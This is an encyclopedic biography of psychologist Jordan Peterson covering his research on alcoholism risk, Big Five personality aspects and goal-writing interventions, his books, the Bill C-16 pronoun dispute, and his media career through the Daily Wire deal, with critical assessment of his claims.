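# Jordan Peterson: his career as psychologist, author and commentator, and his turn to AI

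## Education, research and clinical practice before fame

Jordan Peterson (born 1962) is a Canadian clinical psychologist, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and the author of the bestseller *12 Rules for Life* (2018). He became famous after September 2016, when he posted YouTube videos opposing Bill C-16, a Canadian bill that added gender identity and expression to human rights and hate speech provisions. By then he was 54 and had spent about 25 years in research, teaching and clinical work.

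### Degrees and posts

Peterson grew up in Fairview, in northern Alberta, and his first interest was politics. At 14 he came within 13 votes of a vice-presidency of the Alberta New Democratic Party, the province's main left-wing party, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Jordan Peterson*. He took a BA in political science at the University of Alberta in 1982, then spent a year in Europe, where he began studying the psychological origins of the Cold War. He came back for a second BA, in psychology, in 1984. By then he was preoccupied with why people commit atrocities on behalf of a group, which later became the subject of his first book, *Maps of Meaning* (1999).

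In 1985 he moved to McGill University in Montreal to train as a clinical psychologist under Robert Pihl, who studied alcoholism. His thesis, *Potential Psychological Markers for the Predisposition to Alcoholism*, is dated 1990, but The Canadian Encyclopedia dates the doctorate to 1991. Both may be right, since McGill could have conferred the degree the year after he wrote the thesis. He was a postdoctoral fellow at McGill's Douglas Hospital until June 1993.

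Harvard then hired him as an assistant professor and later made him an associate professor. An EncycloSearch entry quotes an April 1995 profile in The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, on his "willingness to take on any research project". According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, students with unusual project ideas ended up going to him. He already had a following as a lecturer, and Shelley Carson, a doctoral student at the time, later recalled undergraduates crying on the last day of his course.

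Accounts differ on when he left for Toronto. The Canadian Encyclopedia gives 1997. A short biography from the Hungarian college MCC gives 1998, as does *Jordan Peterson*, his author page at The Daily Wire, the US media company that later signed him. The later date seems more likely, because *Chaos, Culture, Curiosity*, an autumn 1998 Harvard Magazine article about his forthcoming book, still describes him as an associate professor at Harvard.

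He became a full professor at Toronto and taught there until about 2017. Most accounts put his retirement in late 2021, but The Canadian Encyclopedia puts his resignation in January 2022. In a National Post article explaining the decision, he objected above all to the university's diversity, equity and inclusion mandates. The university's biography, *Jordan Peterson*, lists him as professor emeritus and credits him and his students and colleagues with more than a hundred scientific papers.

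### Alcohol and inherited risk

Researchers had known since about 1970 that alcoholism runs strongly in families, and twin studies pointed to genes as part of the reason, but they did not know what a person at risk inherits. One way to find out is to study the sons of alcoholic fathers before they develop a drinking problem themselves, because any difference found then cannot be a result of heavy drinking. Pihl's laboratory did such experiments. In one, he and Peter Finn gave alcohol to men at high risk and measured their cardiovascular response to a shock they could not avoid. In his thesis, Peterson looked for psychological markers, or measurable signs, of the predisposition. He also studied the aggression and hyperactivity that often occur in the children of such families.

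*Cognitive Impairment in Children of Alcoholics* (Pihl and Bruce, 1995) summarised this line of research. Children of alcoholics often had weaker verbal skills, abstract thinking and planning. Sons of alcoholic men also did worse on spatial tasks, learning and memory. Researchers proposed that these deficits contribute to behavioural problems, which in turn raise the risk of alcoholism.

Other groups studied different possible markers of alcoholism risk. Schuckit (1995), in *A Long-Term Study of Sons of Alcoholics*, found that men with a family history of alcoholism tended to react less intensely to alcohol. Over half of the men with both the history and the weak reaction had become alcoholics ten years later. This is stronger evidence than a cognitive profile taken at one point in time, because the reaction was measured before the drinking problem developed.

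The markers were of doubtful use for identifying individuals. Pihl and Bruce conceded that only some children of alcoholics show the profile that predicts behavioural problems. In a later review, Mulder (2002) concluded that personality alone explains only a small part of the risk and that there is no "alcoholic personality". Mulder did find that antisocial behaviour and hyperactivity were most consistently associated with alcoholism, which supports the McGill group's interest in them, but they are also associated with many other psychiatric conditions.

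### From adjectives to the Big Five

Peterson's research moved towards personality, where his most substantial paper is about the Big Five. This model describes personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a proneness to negative emotion) and openness/intellect. Researchers derived the traits from the words people use about each other, not from a theory of the mind. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements.

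Researchers ask several hundred people to rate how well each of a long list of adjectives describes themselves or someone they know, then calculate the correlation between every pair of words. People rated high on "talkative" tend to be rated high on "outgoing" too, but neither rating is closely related to "tidy". Factor analysis accounts for each cluster of correlated words with a hypothetical dimension called a factor, and gives every word a loading, which measures how closely the word follows that factor. The loadings have to reproduce the correlations. If only one factor connects two words, and they load on it at 0.8 and 0.7, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst adds factors until the leftover correlations look like noise, and names each factor after the words that load highest on it. The clusters come from the data, but researchers choose the words, when to stop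 adding factors and what to name them.

In 2007 DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson used the method in *Between Facets and Domains* to examine the structure within each of the five traits. Personality questionnaires usually divide each trait into narrow scales called facets. The three psychologists took 75 facet scales, 15 for each trait, from two large questionnaires that 481 adults in the Eugene-Springfield area of Oregon had filled in. As a check, they first analysed all 75 scales together. A factor's eigenvalue shows how much variation it covers, with 1 equal to the variation of a single scale. The first five eigenvalues were 15.2, 10.5, 8.6, 6.2 and 5.0, and the sixth was 1.7. Five factors therefore covered about 60% of the variation and a sixth added little, as the Big Five model predicts.

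They then analysed each trait's 15 facets separately and settled on two factors in every case. They called these the aspects of the trait.

| Trait | Aspects | A questionnaire item for each | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Volatility; Withdrawal | "Get angry easily"; "Worry about things" | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | Compassion; Politeness | "Sympathize with others' feelings"; "Respect authority" | 0.54 |
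| Conscientiousness | Industriousness; Orderliness | "Finish what I start"; "Keep things tidy" | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | Enthusiasm; Assertiveness | "Make friends easily"; "Take charge" | 0.53 |
| Openness/Intellect | Intellect; Openness | "Like to solve complex problems"; "Believe in the importance of art" | 0.51 |

The evidence for two factors per trait is weaker than the table suggests. DeYoung and colleagues admitted that the eigenvalues alone might point to one large factor per trait. They relied on a stricter test, which picks the number of factors that leaves the smallest average squared correlation unexplained. For extraversion, the test gave three factors, and gave two only after they left out the excitement-seeking scale. For conscientiousness, the average was 0.034 with two factors and 0.035 with one. They did have another reason to expect two factors, because an earlier behaviour-genetic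 study by Jang and colleagues had found two genetic factors behind the facets of each trait.

*Between facets and domains* also introduced a free-standing questionnaire of 100 items, developed on 480 Ontario undergraduates. Ninety of the students took it again more than a month later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 on average. FORRT's replication database has one entry for the paper, recorded as a success, but the study repeated was a later one that related the ten aspects to intelligence and did not test the split into ten aspects itself.

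*When Personality Psychologists Are High*, a 2019 post on the Replication Index blog, was much harsher about Peterson as a personality researcher. It groups him with the psychologist Phillip Rushton as an example of "pseudo-science" that attaches grand ideas about human nature to loosely related findings. Its technical criticism is of proposed traits above the Big Five, particularly a single factor for having a generally good personality, which the critic attributes to raters' habit of describing people in a flattering or unflattering way. In 2002, Peterson, DeYoung and Daniel Higgins had argued for two "metatraits" above the Big Five.

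The 2007 paper instead divides each Big Five personality trait into two aspects, and it did check whether people's tendency to describe themselves favourably had produced these aspects. If that bias had produced them, facets with desirable overtones would have gathered in one aspect of each trait and undesirable ones in the other. Eight of the ten aspects contained both kinds. The charge of pseudo-science does not fit this paper, whatever one makes of the theories in his books.

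### Writing about goals

Peterson and Raymond Mar devised a set of online exercises in which people write at length about the future they want and how to reach it. *Setting, Elaborating, and Reflecting on Personal Goals Improves Academic Performance*, a 2010 paper by Morisano, Jacob Hirsh, Peterson, Pihl and others, reported a trial of an adapted version at McGill. Hirsh, Peterson and Mar later proposed psychological entropy, an account of anxiety as uncertainty about what is happening or what to do.

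The 85 students in the trial had volunteered, said they were struggling and had a grade-point average below 3.0, roughly a B. Researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to spend about two and a half hours on eight steps, from describing an ideal future to setting specific goals and planning for obstacles. The other 40 filled in questionnaires, wrote about past experiences and took a career-interest test, so that they too could believe they were getting help. The goal group's average rose from 2.25 in the semester before to 2.91 in the semester after, while the control group's rose from 2.26 to 2.46. Nobody in the goal group dropped below a full course load, but eight control students did, and two of those left university.

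That is a very large effect for one afternoon's writing, but the sample was small and the key statistical comparison only just passed the usual threshold. The benefit appeared only among native English speakers. The number of words students wrote about their ideal future made a difference to their grades, but the number of academic goals they set did not. Morisano and colleagues also pointed out that their volunteers may have been unusually keen to change, and that one later semester is a short follow-up. The University of Toronto presented the result more confidently in a press release titled *Online goal-setting raises university grades* (2010).

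The hardest test came from Peterson's own university. *Goal Setting, Academic Reminders, and College Success* (Dobronyi, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2019) reports a field experiment in the 2014–15 introductory economics course at Toronto's Mississauga campus, where most students commute. Peterson gave the three economists the materials. They randomly assigned 40% of the 1,492 students to a control task, a Big Five questionnaire. The rest did either a two-hour goal-writing exercise or a shorter one with an added lesson on the value of effort, and half of this group could also get reminders by email and text message.

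The goal-writing exercise had no detectable effect on grades. Control students averaged 66.8 out of 100 in the first year. Students in the goal-writing groups averaged 0.2 points less that year and 0.1 points more in the second, both differences well within chance. They were also no more likely to return for a second year. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 7% of a standard deviation, a tenth of the rise in the McGill goal group. Dobronyi and colleagues also tested subgroups. Of 306 estimates, 8 were statistically significant, 5 of them negative, while chance alone should have produced about 15.

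Differences between the two studies offer the program a limited defence. The Toronto exercise had minimum word counts and some different questions, but the more serious difference is in who took part. McGill's students had been at university for a while and felt they were failing, whereas most of the Toronto class had just arrived. Toronto students with weak high school grades did not appear to benefit, but those grades are an imperfect measure of struggling at university. If the exercise helped students like McGill's as much as it seemed to there, and did nothing for everyone else, the Toronto experiment would have missed the effect only if such students made up less than about a tenth of the class. That is possible, but the case for helping students who say they are struggling rests mainly on 85 people, and the case for giving the exercise to a whole class looks poor.

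Other results are mixed. A 2015 study in Rotterdam, co-authored by Peterson, reported larger gains for men and ethnic minority students, but it compared students before and after the program was introduced, without random assignment. At Mohawk College in Ontario, Finnie and colleagues (2017) found that more students stayed enrolled, but found no effect on grades. Schippers, Morisano and colleagues (2020), in *Writing about personal goals and plans regardless of goal type*, tested a version lasting four to six hours and reported better academic performance. They tied the improvement partly to how fully students took part. That link is hard to interpret, because students who properly complete a long, seemingly optional exercise are likely to do the same with their coursework.

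Peterson has a commercial interest in the results of these trials because he, Pihl and Higgins created the Self Authoring Suite, an online product closely related to the exercises tested. They also created UnderstandMyself, a 15-minute personality assessment. The research list on the Self Authoring website includes the McGill, Rotterdam and Mohawk studies but not the Toronto experiment. Peterson's University of Toronto biography credits the suite with helping over 200,000 people "radically improve their future". That claim goes well beyond what the trials measured, which was grades, credits and enrolment.

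### The clinical practice

Peterson saw clients alongside his university work for most of his career. In *Jordan Peterson on Mythology, Fame, and Reading People*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said he was a behavioural psychologist by training who borrowed from other schools of therapy when he needed to. He described the behavioural part as breaking a client's problem into the smallest pieces that the client can solve. The goal-writing program is somewhat similar, with its specific aims and plans for each obstacle.

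Biographies often repeat, without a citation, that he saw about 20 people a week, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. He put his clinical practice on hold in 2017 as lectures and other new projects took up his time, but he kept his licence.

In February 2018 Peterson reached an agreement with the College of Psychologists of Ontario, which licenses and disciplines psychologists in the province, over a complaint of professional misconduct. The complaint concerned his communication with patients and the boundaries he set with them. The College did not think a full disciplinary hearing was necessary and instead accepted his undertaking to work for three months on prioritizing his practice and improving his communication with patients. He had no earlier disciplinary record. This case was separate from the College's later, better-known case about his public statements.

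## The theory in Maps of Meaning and the advice in 12 Rules for Life

Peterson worked on *Maps of Meaning* for more than 13 years and taught from the manuscript at Harvard, when it was still titled *The Gods of War*. Routledge published it in 1999. In more than 500 pages, Peterson uses neuropsychology, mythology and elaborate diagrams to explain atrocities such as the Holocaust and those of the Gulag, the Soviet labour camp system. His later books for general readers are based on this explanation.

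### From a failed plan to an atrocity

Peterson's argument starts from the idea that science describes what things are, but to act, people also need to know what those things mean for them. He thinks they get this from stories. The simplest story covers where a person is, where they would rather be and how to get there. It also determines what they notice. Someone late for a meeting sees a slow lift as an obstacle and hardly notices the plants in the lobby. Small stories are part of larger ones. For example, catching the train is part of keeping a job, which may be part of supporting a family.

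Peterson uses "order" for the situations a person knows how to handle and "chaos" for those where their expectations fail. He drew on Soviet research into the orienting reflex, the involuntary turn of attention towards anything unexpected, and on animal studies of anxiety. A rat in an unfamiliar cage first freezes, then cautiously explores. Peterson concluded that fear and curiosity are both built-in reactions to the unknown, and that an animal becomes calm only once it has explored. The amount of chaos depends on which story failed. A missed train spoils a morning, but a spouse's affair can overturn a person's understanding of the past and their plans.

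Peterson argues that people who share a culture act out similar stories, so they can predict one another and feel safe. A belief system is therefore a kind of territory, which a foreigner, a heretic or an inconvenient fact can threaten as an intruder would. People can respond by revising the belief and going through a period of chaos, or by getting rid of whatever challenges it. Peterson sees atrocity as the second response on a large scale. He also stresses the danger of lying, because people who keep denying their mistakes lose the ability to adapt and come to depend on the group's certainties.

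This plausibly explains why people fight over doctrines that bring them no material gain. It explains much less well why most groups whose beliefs are threatened never commit mass murder. Whether a group does so surely depends on armies, governments and opportunity as well as anxiety.

### Myths as records of behaviour

Peterson argues that myths record how to face chaos. He took the idea of archetypes from the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, who thought these recurring patterns in myths and stories reflect something shared in human minds. Peterson's three main archetypes are the unknown, often shown as a dragon or a Great Mother; the known, shown as a king or Great Father; and the knower, the hero who moves between them. Each has a good and a bad side. Nature feeds people and kills them, and a king can protect or tyrannise. Harvard Magazine illustrated its 1998 article with a Mughal painting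 of the goddess Bhairavi, many-armed and surrounded by skulls and fire, as an image of human anxieties about the unknown.

One of his central examples is the *Enuma Elish*, the Babylonian creation epic. The sea goddess Tiamat threatens the other gods until Marduk defeats her and makes the world from her body. Marduk has exceptional sight and can speak magic words. Peterson takes these powers to represent attention and language, which people use to face the unknown and make it useful.

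Peterson thinks the Babylonians did not have to understand any of this, because knowledge passes from action to image to words. People first learn to behave well without being able to say how. Others imitate those they admire, and act out the behaviour in play and ritual. Storytellers condense it into characters and images, and much later philosophers and lawgivers state it as rules. He borrowed an example from Jean Piaget, the Swiss developmental psychologist, who found that young children could play marbles together before they could explain the rules consistently. Peterson thinks a myth can likewise contain more practical knowledge than its tellers can explain, so disproving a religious story's literal claims is not enough reason to dismiss it.

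Peterson later divided meaning into three classes in *The Meaning of Meaning*. The first comes from the known world, including a person's motives and social identity, and at its most abstract it tends towards dogma or ideology. The second comes from anomalies, the things a person's simplified picture of the world leaves out. The third comes from voluntarily exploring where the known world and anomalies meet, and he connects it with ritual and religion.

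Psychologists have good evidence that people can learn skills they cannot put into words, but this is weak support for the claim that a Babylonian epic records such knowledge. Peterson chose the myths and decided what each figure represents, and if a dragon, a flood and a mother can all stand for chaos, it is hard to think of a myth that would count against his theory. A fairer test would fix the rules of interpretation in advance and apply them to a random sample of myths from unrelated cultures. Even then, a hero might recur only because such stories are easy to remember.

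*Maps of Meaning* sold very few copies at first, and its few early reviews were mostly favorable. The Harvard psychologist Sheldon White called it a "brilliant enlargement of our understanding of human motivation". In the journal *Psycoloquy* in 2000, Maxine Sheets-Johnstone found it repetitive and in places conceptually troubling, but thought its merits far outweighed its faults. The harshest criticism came in 2018, after Peterson had become famous. The philosopher Paul Thagard judged the book defective as anthropology, psychology, philosophy and politics, and Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, called the theory unfalsifiable. Robinson has a point about the myths, but the claims about uncertainty and anxiety can be tested.

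### Psychological entropy

Hirsh, Mar and Peterson put those claims in scientific form in *Psychological Entropy* (2012), which leaves the hero and the dragon aside. They used a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon had devised for information theory:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, Σ means adding up over all the outcomes, and H is the entropy in bits. Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (Jia and Wang, 2024, *Introducing Entropy into Organizational Psychology*). Tossing a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain. Hirsh and colleagues applied the formula to what a person might be perceiving and what that person might do next.

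Suppose a driver is certain to take one route to work. That route has a probability of 1, and log2 1 = 0, so the driver's uncertainty, or entropy, is 0 bits. Then the car breaks down, and the driver is equally likely to call a tow truck, phone a friend, walk or attempt a repair. Each option has a probability of 0.25, and log2 0.25 = −2, so the entropy is −4 × 0.25 × (−2) = 2 bits. If the driver then remembers that the insurance covers towing, the probability of calling a tow truck might rise to 0.7 and the others fall to 0.1 each, which would reduce the entropy to about 1.36 bits. In the model, clear goals and beliefs calm people by similarly reducing the competition between possible actions.

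The model also predicts that people experience this uncertainty as anxiety, and that it is accompanied by activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in detecting conflict, and by the release of noradrenaline, which increases alertness. With two possible outcomes, entropy is highest when the chances are even, so a 50% chance of an electric shock should be more stressful than a certain shock. Archy de Berker and colleagues found this in 2016, using a computer game in which players guessed which rocks hid snakes and got a painful shock for each snake.

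Other evidence gives the model less support. Studies cited in *Counteracting uncertainty* (2025) indicate that anxiety can make it harder for people to adapt when a task changes, especially if they tolerate uncertainty badly. A link between anxiety and difficulty adapting therefore does not show which came first. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, a 2019 review, calls the entropy model descriptive rather than causal because the model offers little beyond an evolutionary argument for why uncertainty should produce anxiety. In *The Psychology of Human Entropy Intuitions* (2020), many people judged entropy by counting the possible outcomes and ignoring their probabilities, and their judgements were unrelated to how uncertain they said they felt. This is a difficulty for the model but does not refute it, since the model does not require people to estimate entropy consciously.

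A more basic difficulty is finding the underlying probabilities, which Jia and Wang point out is far from trivial. Nobody can directly observe that a driver's probability is 0.25. The formula also leaves out the stakes, so choosing between four equally appealing restaurants comes to 2 bits, the same as the breakdown. Peterson's nested stories suggest an answer, because a breakdown on the way to a job interview throws larger plans into doubt and a choice of restaurant does not. But taking those plans into account makes the probabilities even harder to measure.

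Jia and Wang also object that the model does not explain when people seek out uncertainty. Colin DeYoung, Peterson's co-author on the Big Five, had already tried to fill this gap in *The neuromodulator of exploration* (2013). He defined exploration as any behaviour or thought motivated by the reward value of uncertainty, and linked it to the brain chemical dopamine. His account brings back curiosity, which *Maps of Meaning* had included alongside fear.

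### Two rules and a lobster

*12 Rules for Life: An Antidote to Chaos* (2018) grew out of a list of 42 rules that Peterson posted on the website Quora in answer to a question about the most valuable things everyone should know. The book has 12 rules, each the title of an essay that mixes psychology, Bible stories and cases from his practice.

Rule 10, "Be precise in your speech", is close to the entropy model, because naming a problem reduces the number of things it could be, and so the number of things to fear. A couple who never say what is wrong with their marriage have to worry that everything is wrong with it. Peterson retells a children's story by Jack Kent in which a boy finds a small dragon in his house. His mother insists that dragons don't exist, and the dragon grows until it carries the house away. It shrinks once the family admits that it exists.

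Rule 12, "Pet a cat when you encounter one on the street", is mostly about suffering and draws on the serious childhood illness of Peterson's daughter. He advises people in a crisis to plan less far ahead, if necessary only for the next minute instead of the next three months, so that they have fewer possible futures to think about. The rule and the planning advice are both sensible, and neither depends on his reading of myths.

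Rule 1, "Stand up straight with your shoulders back", contains the book's best-known argument. Lobsters fight over shelter. Winners have a higher ratio of serotonin to octopamine, both chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and hold themselves in a larger, more confident posture. Losers shrink and avoid fights, but extra serotonin makes them willing to fight again. Peterson says that humans also have a serotonin system that tracks status. He argues that neither capitalism nor patriarchy can have invented hierarchy, because the ancestors of lobsters and humans separated more than 350 million years ago. He advises readers to stand like winners, so that others treat them better and their mood improves, and to take on responsibility with the same confidence.

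Leonor Gonçalves, a neuroscientist at University College London, objected in *The Conversation* in January 2018 that serotonin affects lobsters and humans differently. More of it makes lobsters more aggressive, whereas researchers associate aggression in humans with low levels. In his Channel 4 interview that month, Peterson denied wanting to model society on lobsters and said only that some continuity between animals and people was inevitable.

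That reply defends the modest claim that hierarchy is older than any human institution. It does not show that people inherited the lobster's version of hierarchy, or how unequal a human society has to be. In a 2020 article in the *International Journal of Jungian Studies*, Gary Clark argued that ancient foragers lived in egalitarian groups and that steep hierarchies arrived with farming. Anthropologists disagree about how equal such groups were, but evidence about humans is clearly more relevant than evidence about lobsters. As for posture, in a 2015 study of 200 people, Eva Ranehill and colleagues found that expansive poses made people feel more powerful but did not change their hormone levels or their willingness to take risks.

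### Sales and reviews

Peterson announced in August 2018 that *12 Rules for Life* had sold two million copies worldwide, and in January 2019 that it had sold three million. Sales reached five million by November 2020 and over ten million by May 2023. In the United States, the hardback sold 692,238 copies in 2018, making it the country's 11th-bestselling book that year.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, admitted in his 2018 review of *12 Rules for Life* that he had bought the book to make fun of it but found that Peterson was good. He compared Peterson to the Christian writer C. S. Lewis because both could make clichés feel meaningful again, a talent he envied because his own patients were desperate. David Brooks wrote in the *New York Times* that Peterson offered young men a harsh but idealistic way to live.

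Several reviewers accepted the advice but objected to the reasons for it. Kelefa Sanneh of *The New Yorker* found much of the advice unobjectionable, if old-fashioned, but thought the appeals to science were among the least convincing parts. The psychologist John Grohol called the advice sound but would not recommend the book because he thought it relied on anecdotes and religious dogma instead of data. Alexander's praise is compatible with both reviews. People who already half believe a piece of advice may need someone who can make them act on it more than they need a new proof, but this doesn't confirm the theory.

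The more serious criticism was political. In *The New York Review of Books*, Pankaj Mishra argued that Peterson ignored the racism and fascism of some of the writers who influenced him, and failed to see how demagogues use myth and tradition. The philosopher Kate Manne called his work misogynistic. A common complaint is that he presents chaos as feminine and then offers an antidote to it. Peterson replies that the symbolism is ancient and that chaos is also the source of everything new. *Maps of Meaning* warns against the tyrannical king as well as the dragon, so Mishra's charge fits it less well than *12 Rules*, where the warning is easier to miss.

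### The later books

*Beyond Order: 12 More Rules for Life* (2021) was partly a correction to *12 Rules for Life*. Peterson said that the first book dealt more with too much chaos and argued for a more conservative view of the world, while the second dealt with too much structure and argued for a more liberal one. Its rules include "Abandon ideology" and "Do not do what you hate". Suzanne Moore of *The Telegraph* gave it four stars out of five and liked the stories from his clinical practice best, but saw little in it for women and no real analysis of power. James Marriott of *The Times* thought that ideas that worked in Peterson's videos were lifeless in print.

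In *We Who Wrestle with God* (2024), Peterson discusses stories from the Hebrew Bible, from Adam and Eve to Jonah, and interprets God largely as the highest thing a person can aim at and as the voice of conscience. Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, compared him in a *Guardian* review to a medieval commentator for whom every story is about the same thing, in this case a stern call to individual heroism. Williams granted that this way of reading has a respectable history. The Catholic bishop Robert Barron had made a related criticism of *12 Rules* six years earlier. Barron admired Peterson's interpretation of Adam and Eve and thought the book valuable for young men, but objected that Peterson treated the Bible as psychology and philosophy with no history in it, and God as an abstraction.

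## From recorded lectures to The Daily Wire

Peterson had appeared on television for years before he became famous. TVOntario, the province's public educational broadcaster, aired a 13-part series based on *Maps of Meaning* in 2004, and from 2008 he was a frequent guest and essayist on its current affairs programme *The Agenda*. In 2013 he opened a YouTube channel for lectures and interviews, and the next year he began posting recordings of two of his Toronto courses, on personality and on *Maps of Meaning*. The recordings cost him little because he was already giving the lectures. By August 2016 viewers were paying him about $1,000 a month through Patreon, a website for regular donations to creators.

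### The dispute over Bill C-16

On 27 September 2016, Peterson posted the first of three videos titled "Professor against political correctness". In it he opposed Bill C-16 and said he would not use students' and colleagues' preferred pronouns. The bill amended the Canadian Human Rights Act and the Criminal Code's provisions on hate propaganda and on sentencing for crimes motivated by hate.

He objected mainly to compelled speech, and thought a law that made people say certain words was much worse than one that forbade others. He believed that radical activists had invented gender-neutral pronouns such as "ze", and that anyone who used them on demand would be professing the activists' theory of gender. In a National Post article that November, he called their ideology frighteningly similar to the Marxism that had killed at least 100 million people. He pointed out that the Ontario Human Rights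 Commission already treated refusing someone's chosen pronoun as possible discrimination, and he expected officials to read the federal law the same way. A tribunal could then fine him, he would refuse to pay, and he could end up in jail. On *The Agenda*, he said he would go on hunger strike if jailed.

He was less absolute about individual students. When a reporter asked whether he would use a student's preferred pronoun, he said it would depend on how the student asked, and that he would probably refuse if he detected a political motive.

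Brenda Cossman, a law professor at Toronto who debated him at the university that November, replied that he had misread the law. The Criminal Code's hate provisions cover advocating genocide and stirring up hatred against a group, and Canadian courts reserve them for extreme cases, far more serious than using the wrong pronoun. Cossman accepted that refusing to use someone's pronouns could be discrimination under human rights law, but that is a civil matter, for which a tribunal might order compensation or training. The Canadian Bar Association also supported the bill and rejected the claim that it would compel speech.

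Bill C-16 also largely didn't apply to Peterson's work as a Toronto professor. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers the federal government and industries such as banks and airlines, while Ontario universities fall under the province's own code, which had included gender identity and expression since 2012. Peterson's worry about tribunals had more basis. In 2021 British Columbia's human rights tribunal awarded $30,000 to Jessie Nelson, a restaurant server. Nelson's manager had persistently used the wrong pronouns, and the employer fired Nelson after Nelson complained. The case concerned an employee's treatment at work under provincial law, and nobody faced jail. Peterson was wrong that the bill made misusing pronouns a crime, but he was right that human rights law can require compensation for it in some settings.

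Some university staff misread the law as Peterson had. In November 2017, staff at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario reprimanded Lindsay Shepherd, a teaching assistant, for showing a class a clip of Peterson debating pronouns on *The Agenda*. They said, among other reasons, that showing it broke Bill C-16. Shepherd had recorded the meeting, and the university apologised. The incident gave Peterson's supporters a real example of the law discouraging discussion, though the law did not forbid what Shepherd had done.

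Peterson's university sent him two warning letters, and transgender groups, faculty and unions accused him of helping to create a climate for hate. He also gained political influence. Maxime Bernier, then running to lead the federal Conservatives, dropped his support for the bill after meeting him, and senators who opposed it often cited him. Peterson testified to a Senate committee in May 2017, and the Senate passed the bill the next month by 67 votes to 11.

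### Donations, Channel 4 and the tour

The dispute brought Peterson an audience, whose support raised his Patreon income to $14,000 a month by January 2017, more than $50,000 by July and over $80,000 by May 2018, or nearly $1 million a year. He used some of it to hire a crew to film his 2017 courses. People who came for the pronoun videos found many lectures already online, which is probably one reason he stayed prominent longer than most people who become famous for a single controversy.

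In April 2017, Canada's federal research council for the social sciences rejected a grant application from Peterson for the first time in his career. He called the decision retaliation, while the council said its committees consider only the application's contents. Rebel News, a far-right Canadian outlet, then raised C$195,000 for him from the public, reportedly as much as three years of research funding, and he no longer needed a university or a grant committee to pay for his work.

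He also began selling the same material in several forms. He started a podcast in December 2016, and in May 2017 he began a series of theatre lectures on Genesis, which he released as videos and podcast episodes. By August 2018 his YouTube channel had more than 1.8 million subscribers and 65 million views. It has since passed 8 million subscribers and a billion views.

His best-known interview was with Cathy Newman of Britain's Channel 4 News in January 2018, the month *12 Rules for Life* came out. Newman asked why his right to free speech should trump a transgender person's right not to be offended. He answered that people have to risk being offensive to think, and that Newman was rightly risking offending him. She was briefly lost for words, and the clip spread widely. Several commentators thought she had repeatedly restated his views in a more extreme form. Newman then received so much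 misogynistic abuse and so many threats that Channel 4 consulted security specialists. Peterson told his supporters to back off but denied that the abuse reflected misogyny.

Newman's interviewing got more attention than the weakness of one of Peterson's answers. He said that analysing several causes at once shows that the gender pay gap "doesn't exist". He was right that the raw gap is a poor measure of unequal pay for the same work, but such analyses shrink the gap without eliminating it. Using US data for 2010, the economists Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn found that women earned about 21% less an hour than men, and about 8% less after allowing for differences in education, experience, occupation and industry. The remaining 8% is not necessarily discrimination, but allowing for occupation hides any discrimination that keeps women out of well-paid jobs.

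Peterson then went on a world tour for the book. He later estimated that he had posed for 30,000 photographs with fans in 15 months. One photograph, which showed him with his arm around a man whose shirt read "I'm a proud Islamophobe", led Cambridge University to withdraw a visiting fellowship in March 2019. Peterson blamed an "ill-informed, ignorant and ideologically-addled mob", but said he would stop posing with people in provocative political clothing.

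In January 2019 Peterson deleted his Patreon account, his largest source of regular donations, to protest the company's ban on Carl Benjamin, an anti-feminist YouTuber who had used racist language. He and the talk show host Dave Rubin announced their own platform, Thinkspot, but it was still in testing that December and most reviews were bad. Illness linked to dependence on benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, stopped much of his work in 2019 and 2020.

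### Climate models on Joe Rogan's podcast

Peterson returned to podcasting in 2021 and gave up his university post. He had once imagined teaching at Toronto for the rest of his life, but he told Peter Robinson in a Hoover Institution interview that by then he was too well known and too provocative to return to the classroom. He also began commenting on subjects further from psychology. In January 2022 he told Joe Rogan, host of one of the world's most popular podcasts, that the climate is too complicated to model accurately. He argued that "climate" is about everything, but a model contains only a limited set of variables, so someone has to decide what to leave out. He added that errors grow as a model runs further into the future.

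Climate scientists replied that he had confused climate projections with weather forecasts. Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick of the University of New South Wales told *The Guardian* that he sounded intelligent but was completely wrong. A weather forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere, and small errors in measuring that state make the forecast useless after about two weeks. A climate projection estimates how long-run averages change when the planet retains more heat. For example, Toronto is predictably warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular July day months ahead.

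Scientists can also check old projections against what happened. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2019), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after they corrected for modellers' wrong guesses about greenhouse gases and other outside influences on the climate, which are separate from the models' physics.

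Peterson would have had a better case had he said that climate models leave a lot of uncertainty. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by between 2.5 and 4°C, which is a wide range for anyone planning sea walls. His actual objection, that the models leave things out, would rule out nearly every model in science, including the Big Five model of personality he used in his own work. The Big Five leaves out almost everything about a person, and Peterson had rightly judged it by how well its few factors reproduce the data.

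### The Daily Wire deal

The commentator Ben Shapiro, the film director Jeremy Boreing and Caleb Robinson founded The Daily Wire, a right-wing media company, in 2015. On 29 June 2022 it launched DailyWire+, a subscription streaming service, with Peterson as one of its main attractions. The company got the right to distribute his video and podcast library, and he agreed to make bonus material and specials. Subscribers got an ad-free version of his podcast, extra conversation with guests, and series such as a seminar on Exodus, which began that November. Most of his interviews remained free on YouTube, where they also advertised the service.

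Peterson explained in *Why I Joined DailyWire+* that he liked working with Shapiro and thought they could do things together that would be hard to do apart. He described the plan as a "multimedia empire" of education, journalism and entertainment, including children's programmes, that would resist the "woke authoritarianism" he saw at companies like Disney.

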